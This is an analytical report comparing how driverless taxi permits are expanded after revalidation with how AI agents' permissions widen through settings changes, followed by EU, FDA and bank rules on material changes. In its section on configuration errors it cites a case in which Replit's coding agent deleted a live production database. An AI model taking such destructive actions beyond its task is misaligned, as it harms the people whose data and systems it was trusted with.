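# Widening what an autonomous system may do: revalidation in robotaxis and settings changes in AI agents

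## Operating envelopes and the two ways of widening them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions, actions and resources its operator allows. A driverless taxi's envelope covers streets, speeds and weather. An office software agent's envelope covers the files it may open, the accounts it may use and what it may do without asking first.

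Operators tend to start with a narrow envelope and widen it. Robotaxi companies usually add one city, road type or speed at a time, after new testing and, in some places, a regulator's approval. Companies that use AI agents widen the envelope by changing settings, often without new testing.

### What a robotaxi permit records

Engineers call the operating envelope of an automated vehicle its operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the standards body SAE International, is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". According to guidance from the University of York, the car must drive safely while those conditions hold and detect when they stop holding. It must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by achieving a "minimum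 risk condition", such as a stop clear of traffic. If the developer can't show that the car is safe enough within the chosen conditions, the remedy may be to restrict them further.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's public roads, and its permits provide examples of ODDs. According to the DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders*, the developer WeRide may drive only in San Jose and Santa Clara, during the day, at up to 50 mph and in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions. Zoox may drive at any hour, but only in Foster City at up to 40 mph and in one part of San Francisco at up to 45 mph. An older DMV list restricted the company Nuro to 25 to 35 mph in fair weather. Another entry on that list, for stretches of interstate, excluded flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog.

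Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, has a far wider permit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) sets out the domain that the DMV approved on January 11, 2024: freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads with posted limits up to 65 mph, at any hour, in rain and fog. The domain excluded snow or ice on the road, off-road driving and one-way mountain roads. By August 2026, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), it included every speed limit and all rain and fog, and the only weather it still excluded was widespread snow or ice. Within the permit's limits, Waymo can tighten or loosen what its cars do by time of day, road feature, weather or area.

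California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" in areas outside the disclosed domain. The duty is looser for conditions that come and go, such as fog, ice or construction zones. The manufacturer must list the ones its cars can't handle reliably and describe how the driving system reacts when it meets them. The certificate is weaker than an independent test because it is a company's statement about its own design, but it does commit the company to building the boundary into the car.

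### What an AI agent's envelope consists of

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes. Here it means a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending email or making payments. At each step, the model produces either a text reply or a tool call that includes the inputs the tool needs. Software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then produces its next step. Some agents have a fixed job and only the tools for it, while general-purpose agents have a broad range of tools and an open-ended set of tasks.

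Researchers have started to borrow the ODD for such systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes one for AI in general and notes that AI auditors have mostly not prioritized defining an operating envelope. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would have banks and insurers record an agent's use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure, and offers a preliminary list of fifty-two use cases. These are proposals, and in most offices today the closest thing to an ODD is a page of settings.

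OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT and share among staff, are a good example because OpenAI documents the settings in detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* and OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describe these controls:

| Part of the envelope | What the setting controls | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Apps such as Slack or Google Drive, web search, custom connectors | Editors, among apps that administrators have enabled; only the owner sets up custom connectors |
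| Credentials | Whether the agent works through each user's own account or one shared account | The agent's builder; administrators decide who may publish agents with shared accounts |
| Data sources | Attached files, up to 10 GB per agent, and whatever the connected apps can reach | Editors add files; administrators choose the apps |
| Task instructions | Plain-language text describing the job | Editors |
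| Spending limits | Caps for the whole workspace or for a role, with none for a single agent as of April 2026 | Administrators |
| Approval rules | "Always ask" before the agent changes anything in an app, by default; "Never ask" for some apps | The agent's builder |

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises building an agent "in minutes". To change a live agent, the builder only has to alter a setting and select "Update". Previewing the agent on a sample prompt first is optional.

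These changes are better recorded than their speed might suggest. Builders can look through earlier versions and republish one. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, a compliance interface provides every agent's full configuration, an audit log of every change and a trace of every run. OpenAI says nearly all log entries appear within thirty minutes of the event. Customers on the cheaper Business plan don't get that interface. Even a complete log of changes doesn't establish whether an agent is safe with its wider permissions, so someone still has to check that.

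This kind of edit is a configuration change, meaning a change to an agent's tools, credentials, data access, task instructions or approval rules that leaves the model unchanged. Revalidation means gathering and reviewing new evidence that a system is safe enough after a change to it or to its envelope. Robotaxi companies treat revalidation as routine. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes applying the same analysis the company used for its first launch before any safety-relevant software update, new area or new vehicle model. Waymo checks twelve acceptance criteria, and internal safety boards have a role in the decision. OpenAI's process for editing an agent has no equivalent revalidation step.

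OpenAI puts its limits where most of the industry does. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen limited the agent with scope settings such as permitted folders or networks, fifteen asked a person to approve actions as they came up, and fourteen used written policies. None of the products relied on the model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

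### Freeways and outgoing email

On November 12, 2025, Waymo began offering freeway trips to public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that people who had opted in to new features got access first. Waymo has since narrowed the service.

OpenAI's sales team, by comparison, has an office agent that researches new leads and drafts follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox. Another company might have an agent that reads Outlook mail and suggests replies, and decide to let it send them. Microsoft treats reading and sending as separate permissions, which OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists as Mail.Read and Mail.Send. To expand what the agent may do, the company would grant Mail.Send, switch on the matching action in ChatGPT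 and make that action available to the agent.

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies. The DMV had approved a domain that included freeways by January 2024, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger service, gave its approval on March 1, 2024. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) records five protests, from local governments, transport agencies and a taxi workers' group. Staff rejected them all, partly because their review covered only Waymo's passenger safety plan, while the DMV was responsible for the safety of the driving itself. Within the limits the regulators had set, Waymo alone made the last and most consequential decision, which was when to put the public on freeways. It waited another twenty months to do so.

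For the email agent, a Microsoft administrator grants the permission, a ChatGPT administrator enables the action and the agent's builder adds it. These may be three people or, in a small firm, one, but they all work for the company that wants the emails sent. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a policy called "Enable all new actions", which automatically switches on any actions an app gains later, so the ChatGPT administrator may have enabled an action before it existed. Microsoft's permission remains a separate check.

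The two cases differ most in testing. Waymo (2024) announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own employees nearly two years before the public launch. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) reports millions of freeway miles with employees and guests in all three regions, along with other testing and work with safety officials. This is the company's own account, and the announcement gives no crash rate for those miles. The email agent needs far less testing. Its builder can try a sample prompt in the preview. OpenAI advises administrators to define review, approval and rollback expectations before the broad rollout of any agent that can write to outside systems, but lets the customer decide what those expectations are.

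Both systems had something to keep them within the old boundary. When a Waymo car meets conditions outside its current operating parameters, its driving system should bring it to a minimal risk condition. For the public launch, though, Waymo had set the relevant boundary itself, well inside the permit, and could move it without asking the DMV again.

Up to three barriers can keep the email agent from sending a message on its own. Without the Mail.Send permission, an attempt to send produces an error. If the send action is disabled in ChatGPT, the agent has no way to send. If approvals are on, the message waits for a person. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer checked the draft and clicked "Allow", and the email reached another inbox seconds later. A builder could also widen the envelope partway by allowing messages only to one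 company's addresses. Such constraints restrict what the agent can ask an app to do but don't filter what the app returns, so an agent barred from searching for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it through another permitted search.

### Limits built into the car, limits laid around the model

The most important difference is where the limit is enforced. In a robotaxi, the system that drives the car also keeps it in its area, detects bad conditions and brings it to a stop. The manufacturer develops and tests these functions together, and California now asks for a safety case covering the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Opening a new road type means showing that the car can drive there.

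An agent's limits restrict a general-purpose model that could already attempt the wider task. Before anyone grants Mail.Send, the model can write a persuasive email and fill in the recipient, subject and body for a send command. Google's Gemini told the TechRadar reviewer that it couldn't send messages or get into the reviewer's accounts, but it could help with drafting. The obstacle was access, which can be granted in minutes because the model doesn't have to learn anything. For the same reason, a good record inside the old envelope is weak support for the new one. Months of sensible drafts that a salesperson read before sending are some evidence about the model's writing, but much weaker evidence about what happens when nobody reads the draft or when an incoming message contains instructions planted by a stranger.

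A mistake in the settings can therefore be enough to cause harm. Wang and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Investigators traced the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Written instructions are an even weaker limit, because they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

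The contrast between cars and agents has exceptions. Waymo also adjusts its cars through operating parameters, which are settings of a kind, and the possible actions of an agent with two narrow tools are easier to specify than those of one with a command line. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would make agents more like cars by requiring them to recognize a request outside their assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. For now, agent builders mostly depend on restrictions set outside the agent.

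The first question about any widening, of a car or of an agent, is what evidence supports it. Under California's current rules, a robotaxi company that wants to amend its domain needs an updated safety case and, for ordinary passenger cars, at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. An agent's builder may have run only one sample prompt, or none, before changing the agent's settings.

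Scope also builds up differently over many widenings. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) publicly lists the dated steps in which Waymo's California territory grew: San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2022, parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and a much larger area in November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that this last step took in Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, up to the Mexican border. An agent's scope often grows through single clicks on "always allow", each of which removes one future permission prompt. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to shrink the boundary again.

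## Deciding whether a robotaxi change needs a new approval

A regulator can list in advance the changes that need its approval, or it can set a general test, such as whether a change is "material", and leave the operator to apply it first. In California, the DMV uses a list of seven changes when it reviews the driving, and the CPUC applies a general test to passenger service.

### The seven changes

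The California DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt*, a company that already has a permit to carry the public must submit an amended application and a $3,275 fee before it makes any listed change, and it can't deploy cars with the change until the DMV approves. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the drafting, records that the department unintentionally removed the requirement to wait for approval from the proposed text and then restored it.

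The table sets the list beside Waymo's permit as it stood after an expansion in November 2025, which Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes.

| Change that needs an amended application | What Waymo's permit already covered |
|---|---|
| A different level of automation | Operation with or without a driver |
| A new roadway type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
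| A top speed more than 15 mph above the permit's | Every speed limit |
| A new geographic area | Large mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Removal of a restricted condition | All weather except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| A new make or model of vehicle | The Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai |
| Different days or hours | All hours |

At level 3 of SAE International's automation scale, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over, while a level 4 car needs no such person within its domain. Restricted conditions are those the company has listed as too hard for its cars, such as black ice. Removing a condition from that list widens the domain even if the map stays the same.

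The broader a robotaxi company's permit is, the fewer changes need a new approval from the DMV. Nuro's older permit covered only low speeds and fair weather, so almost every change on the list would have needed one. Waymo's permit is broader, and the changes that would still need approval are new territory, new vehicle models, and driving in snow or ice.

Under the speed rule, the DMV measures an increase against the speed in the approved permit, so a company can't avoid review by adding 10 mph at a time. But a car approved for 35 mph could go to 50 mph without an application, and the higher speed is much more dangerous to a pedestrian in its path.

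### What an amendment requires

Before applying for an amendment, the company must test ordinary passenger cars for at least 25,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". This is half the mileage required for a first permit. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles for either a first permit or an amendment, and heavy trucks need 250,000 for an amendment. The company may test with or without a safety driver on board.

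The rule doesn't specify how to divide the miles among neighborhoods, road types or weather conditions. Twenty-five cars driving 100 miles a day each would finish in ten days. So few miles provide little evidence about rare crashes, so approval depends mostly on the safety case.

The application must include a comprehensive description of an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. It has to cover five subjects:

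- functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by faults
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The California DMV's first draft called for a "completed" safety case with the evidence attached. After industry comments, the DMV settled for a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous" and companies keep revising a safety case throughout a system's life. Staff may ask for more information and may consult outside experts, but otherwise they judge only the company's account of its evidence.

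An applicant for a first permit must also submit records of the previous year's crashes, hard-braking events and immobilized vehicles. The amendment rules don't require these records again. But a company that already carries the public must file crash reports and quarterly figures on miles and immobilized vehicles, so the DMV should have a record to compare with the new safety case.

The company must notify local authorities but does not need their approval. It must certify that it has written to them with its domain, a list of the public roads its cars will use, the start date, the days and hours of operation, and a contact. It sends a copy to the DMV.

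The DMV then has 30 business days to say whether the application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to point out deficiencies in its content. For driverless cars, it also has to wait 30 days after a public notice. The rules set no deadline for the final decision, but an application expires after a year if the DMV has requested missing material or corrections and still hasn't approved it. The DMV must approve the application if the company has supplied everything and the DMV is satisfied that the driving system doesn't pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

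### One expansion through two agencies

Waymo's largest California expansion took place under the earlier rules but went through the same two agencies. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved new territory that included San Diego and Sacramento, and let Waymo use its new Ojai vehicle throughout its old and new areas. Under the current list, this application would count as making two of the seven changes. The rest of the domain stayed as it had been since March 2025.

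Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval before it could charge passengers in the new territory. If a company plans a change that would "materially affect" how it protects passengers under its current passenger safety plan, the commission requires an updated one. The company submits the plan in an advice letter, a formal filing that commission staff can approve without a commissioners' vote.

Waymo filed on January 28, 2026, and anyone could protest within 20 days. The new plan covered the territory and the Ojai, as well as smaller changes such as letting riders honk the horn and move their pickup point in real time. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, reported the commission's approval on August 14.

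Earlier expansions had moved much faster, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) and the company's other filings.

| Main territory added | DMV approval | Filing with the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| San Jose and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 1, 2025 |
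| San Diego, Sacramento, and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | Reported August 14, 2026 |

The commission took about six weeks to review the 2024 filing and five to review the 2025 one, but six and a half months to review the 2026 one. Waymo added to the wait by taking almost ten weeks to file.

One large approval can then support many small launches. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described the August decision as opening more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles as well as the two new cities. By late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across five places, including Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

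Freeways were different, because Waymo had permission long before it offered service. The DMV had included them in the domain by January 2024. It had probably done so earlier, since Waymo described that month's changes to the domain as new territory and new weather conditions and did not mention road types. Public freeway rides began at least 22 months after the DMV gave permission.

The March 2025 amendment removed the domain's 65 mph ceiling, so it covered all speed limits. California's highest limit is 70 mph, so under the current list that change wouldn't need an application by itself. Launching public freeway rides wouldn't need one either, because the permit already included freeways.

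The DMV's approval was therefore little indication of when Waymo's cars were ready to take the public onto freeways. Waymo judged that by its own release criteria. A year after the launch, it paused freeway rides nationwide when two traffic incidents led California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

### Changes the list leaves out

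Software is the largest omission, since a company can replace much of the code that drives its cars without filing an amendment, as long as the level of automation, roads, speeds, area, conditions, vehicle and hours stay within the permit. The DMV requires companies to certify that they will make updates available at least once a year, or as often as safety requires, and that they will keep maps current continually. For privately owned cars, the manufacturer must block autonomous driving until the owner has installed any available update that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". The manufacturer is responsible for the validation, and the DMV doesn't approve each release.

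An earlier draft had an eighth item on the list, but the California DMV dropped it because it could delay useful changes, such as a quick software update that helps first responders disengage the driving system. The department said it could still review such changes through a request for information, or when a company next applied for something else, such as new territory.

Neither is a dependable substitute. The rules tie requests for information to incidents, so a risky update may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A company with a permit as broad as Waymo's may not need to apply for anything else for a long time.

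The draft also required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any "material" modification to its core elements. Commenters objected that nobody could tell what "material" meant and that reporting every change would be a burden. The DMV withdrew the requirement. The CPUC still uses nearly the same word in its test, and in practice the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

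Fleet size isn't on the list either, so a company can add cars without an amendment, although fleet size changes the risk. A fault that strands a car once in ten thousand trips is a nuisance in a fleet of fifty but a traffic problem in a fleet of several thousand. Robotaxis also tend to share software, so the same mistake can appear across a city on the same day. The DMV can order a company to shrink its fleet after problems occur.

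New driving behavior is harder to classify. Suppose a company teaches its cars to merge more assertively, or to cross a double yellow line to get around a parked truck. The map and the permit stay the same, but pedestrians and other drivers now face a car that acts differently. As a partial safeguard, California's DMV may immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys "autonomous vehicle functions" that it didn't disclose in its application. But it's hard to say whether more assertive merging is a new function or an improvement to an old one.

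A separate provision lets the DMV suspend a company's permit if the company doesn't tell the department within ten business days about changes to the information or certifications in its application. This may bring some unlisted changes to the DMV's attention, but the company can go ahead with them without waiting for an answer.

### Nevada, Texas and Germany

Nevada fills two of these gaps. In August 2026 its transportation authority approved three companies for paid driverless service in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies need prior approval to change the approved domain, the geofence (the digital boundary of the service area) or the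 "operating parameters". Waymo adjusts those parameters freely in California, so if the Nevada authority applied this rule literally, it would require approval for more changes than California does, perhaps even for a temporary adjustment for bad weather.

Texas focuses on whether a company may operate at all. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that new rules would require licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. Senate Bill 2807, the 2025 law behind the rules, requires companies to get state authorization for driverless commercial service. To get it, a company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The law sets no minimum test mileage. Unlike California, Texas has no list of changes, such as adding a city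 or road type, for which an authorized company must go back to the state.

In Dallas, for example, Waymo opened its service to people on an interest list in February 2026 and to everyone on August 4. It also planned to begin driverless freeway tests, which Waymo's *From the road* (2026) called "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". The announcement mentioned no state approval between the tests and the rides. On freeways, then, Texas and California differ less than their rules suggest, because Waymo chose the date in California too.

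Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and the responsible authority in each federal state approves the area where it will run. A company that wants to serve a district outside that area has to seek approval from the state authority again, even if the car and its software are unchanged.

Operators therefore have the most discretion in Texas, where an authorized company can choose its next city or road type. In California, a company can make that choice only inside the approved domain, though it can also make any change that isn't on the list. In Germany and Nevada, a company can decide how quickly to expand within an approved area, subject to the fleet cap in Nevada, but it can't extend the area on its own.

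### The dispute over approving each expansion

The industry's best argument is that driving skill carries over. Waymo told the CPUC that its technology had proved "highly transferable to new environments" and that it validates its system thoroughly before operating without drivers in any new area. If that's right, a new area poses few new problems, and a state review mostly repeats work the company has done. The DMV accepts part of this reasoning for heavy trucks. A trucking company seeking an amendment may do up to 200,000 of its 250,000 test miles in other states, if the conditions there are the same or comparable. The DMV gives no such credit for passenger cars, so Waymo's freeway miles in Phoenix wouldn't count toward a California minimum.

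Delay also does harm if robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace. The CPUC approved San Diego and Sacramento almost nine months after the DMV did. The DMV had already reviewed the driving, so the objection to delay is stronger against the CPUC's review than against the DMV's.

California DMV defended its power to refuse amendments by arguing that they may bring significant changes to the domain, the vehicle technology or the deployment strategy, and that these can "materially affect the safety profile" of the cars. A good record in one setting may not hold in another. Waymo's filing cited a crash comparison to support its safety claims, but the comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets, so it couldn't establish whether the cars were safe on freeways.

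ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes two incidents in Texas, one in March when a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and one in April when another drove into floodwater. A review before launch might not have caught either problem, and 25,000 miles of driving in dry weather would not have tested how the car handles floodwater. But a regulator can ask about local conditions such as reversible lanes and sudden flooding before the public starts riding.

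Which side has the stronger argument depends on the expansion. The argument that experience transfers is good for a suburb next to one the cars already serve, but poor for a city with steep hills or regular flooding. California's rules treat each as a new geographic area and set the same mileage minimum for both. A company could meet that minimum without learning much in the suburb, or without testing enough in the city.

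## Deciding whether a change to an AI system is material

A robotaxi company in California operates under a permit that it may have to amend when it changes its service. Most AI agents have no such permit, so a regulator has authority over a change only if the agent falls under rules written for something else: high-risk uses of AI, medical devices, banks' statistical models or the largest AI models. Each set of rules has its own test for whether a change is material, meaning large enough to require revalidation or a new approval.

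Whether a change is material often depends on whether the rules cover models or whole systems. Giving an agent a new tool changes the system but not the model, so the two kinds of rules can treat that change differently.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, concern high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, grade students or assess people's creditworthiness, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as elevators. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfills the Act's requirements, which cover data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk,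 the provider does the assessment itself.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the system legally counts as a new one, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if the same customer keeps using it.

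The provider first decides whether a change qualifies, though national authorities can dispute the decision later. The provider also describes the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If it describes an agent as "answering customers' questions", letting the agent edit accounts looks like a new purpose. If it had written "handling customers' accounts", the same change might not count as one. A broad description therefore has much the same effect as a broad robotaxi permit, except that the provider has to assess the system for everything the description covers.

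Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. According to *Recital 128*, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them as part of the conformity assessment. This exception doesn't fit an agent that gains a permission well, because the agent hasn't learned anything. Its provider would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification and argue that it had planned the permission from the start.

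A company that merely uses an AI system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

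Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident with an agent. If a company with a general office agent adds an instruction to rank job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, even though the edit may take only a minute and doesn't change the model. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

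Providers of agent platforms have good reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft guidance from the Commission would bring such platforms under the high-risk rules unless their technical documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude those uses. If providers do so, the customer who edits the settings will be responsible, and may know much less than the provider about how the system behaves.

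Companies don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general date of August 2, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

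Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, which the Act's recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Classifying a change to an older system as substantial can therefore trigger all the high-risk duties for the first time, so the provider has a strong reason to conclude that the change is minor.

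### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device rules cover software that diagnoses or treats patients. If a device reached the market through the FDA's most common route, known as 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a new clearance. If it decides the change doesn't, it keeps its reasons on file and makes the change.

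That process is awkward for AI software that a manufacturer expects to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes these plans as a way for the agency to authorize later changes within the first marketing application. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) found it close to the draft, except that its title now covers all AI-enabled software and not only machine learning. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

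A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarizes as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In more detail:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It specifies whether the software will make the change automatically or staff will make it, and whether every device will get it or only some.
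2. The modification protocol sets out the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Some software warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. The plan for such software might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches at least 95% of real emergencies in a separate set of test cases. The manufacturer could then release a version that catches 96% without asking the FDA again, but the plan wouldn't permit releasing one that catches 93%, however many false alarms it avoids.

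Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* confirms that a manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change a plan covers. The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include improving accuracy or accepting the same kind of image from another brand of scanner. The device must stay within its intended use, so the intensive care software couldn't start recommending drug doses under its plan. The manufacturer applies the ordinary test to any change outside the plan, and generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

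The FDA sees the tests and the pass marks, but not each version's results before release. The manufacturer commits to the tests and pass marks before it knows how a new version will score. A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its software meets.

Such a plan would suit an agent's permissions in some ways. A company often knows months ahead that it wants its support agent to edit accounts and later issue refunds, so it could list both changes and write tests for them. Choosing a measure is harder. The share of emergencies that software catches is a fairly clear measure, but an agent with write access can go wrong in many unrelated ways, and a test set covers only those that someone thought of.

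### Revalidating models in banks

US banks have had a practice of revalidating models when their use changes since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's letter introducing it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

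Under that letter, a bank should review every model at least once a year and verify that any extension of a model beyond its original scope is valid. The full guidance added that material changes to a model should also go through validation. Validation has three elements:

- checking that the model's design and assumptions are sound
- monitoring whether it still works as products, clients and markets change
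- comparing its outputs with what actually happened, including in periods that its developers didn't use to build it

SR 11-7's provision on extending a model's scope deals with the same problem that arises when an agent gets a new permission. Suppose a bank built a model to predict credit card defaults and wants to use it for car loans. Its record on credit cards is weak evidence about car loans, because the borrowers and the collateral are different. SR 11-7 treated the new use as something to verify, even though the model was unchanged.

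The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, also said that validators should generally be people who did not develop or use the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically. The letter did not define a material change, so banks had to decide what counted as one, and their examiners could question the decision afterwards.

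On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as more closely tailored to each bank's risks. The new text, Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser on each of these points:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model's purpose, the scope of changes and other factors |
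| Use beyond the original scope | Verify that the extension is valid | Consider additional analysis and review existing controls |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the outcome | Quality depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes it |
| Main audience | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and complexity | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

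SR 26-2 still calls for challenge by experts with "sufficient independence", but it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the agencies say, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The OCC said in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use such systems. Even the 2011 definition would have fitted an agent badly, because an agent that changes a customer's address doesn't produce a quantitative estimate.

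The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but it also covers ordinary customer service agents. OCC (2026) bases its approach on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. For instance, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

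According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document an agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take and when a person must step in, both before deployment and again after a material change. The bank may also reassess the risk, considering how easily someone could reverse the agent's actions and how broad its permissions are.

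This comes closer than the other rules to treating a configuration change as a reason for revalidation. It's also among the weakest, because the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner may question a bank that gives an agent new permissions without retesting it, but the bank hasn't broken a rule in the framework.

### New tools and new versions of frontier models

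Rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, concern the model itself. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, separates general-purpose models from AI systems for legal certainty. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by whether developers can build it into many different products. It gives developers of the most powerful models extra duties to manage "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

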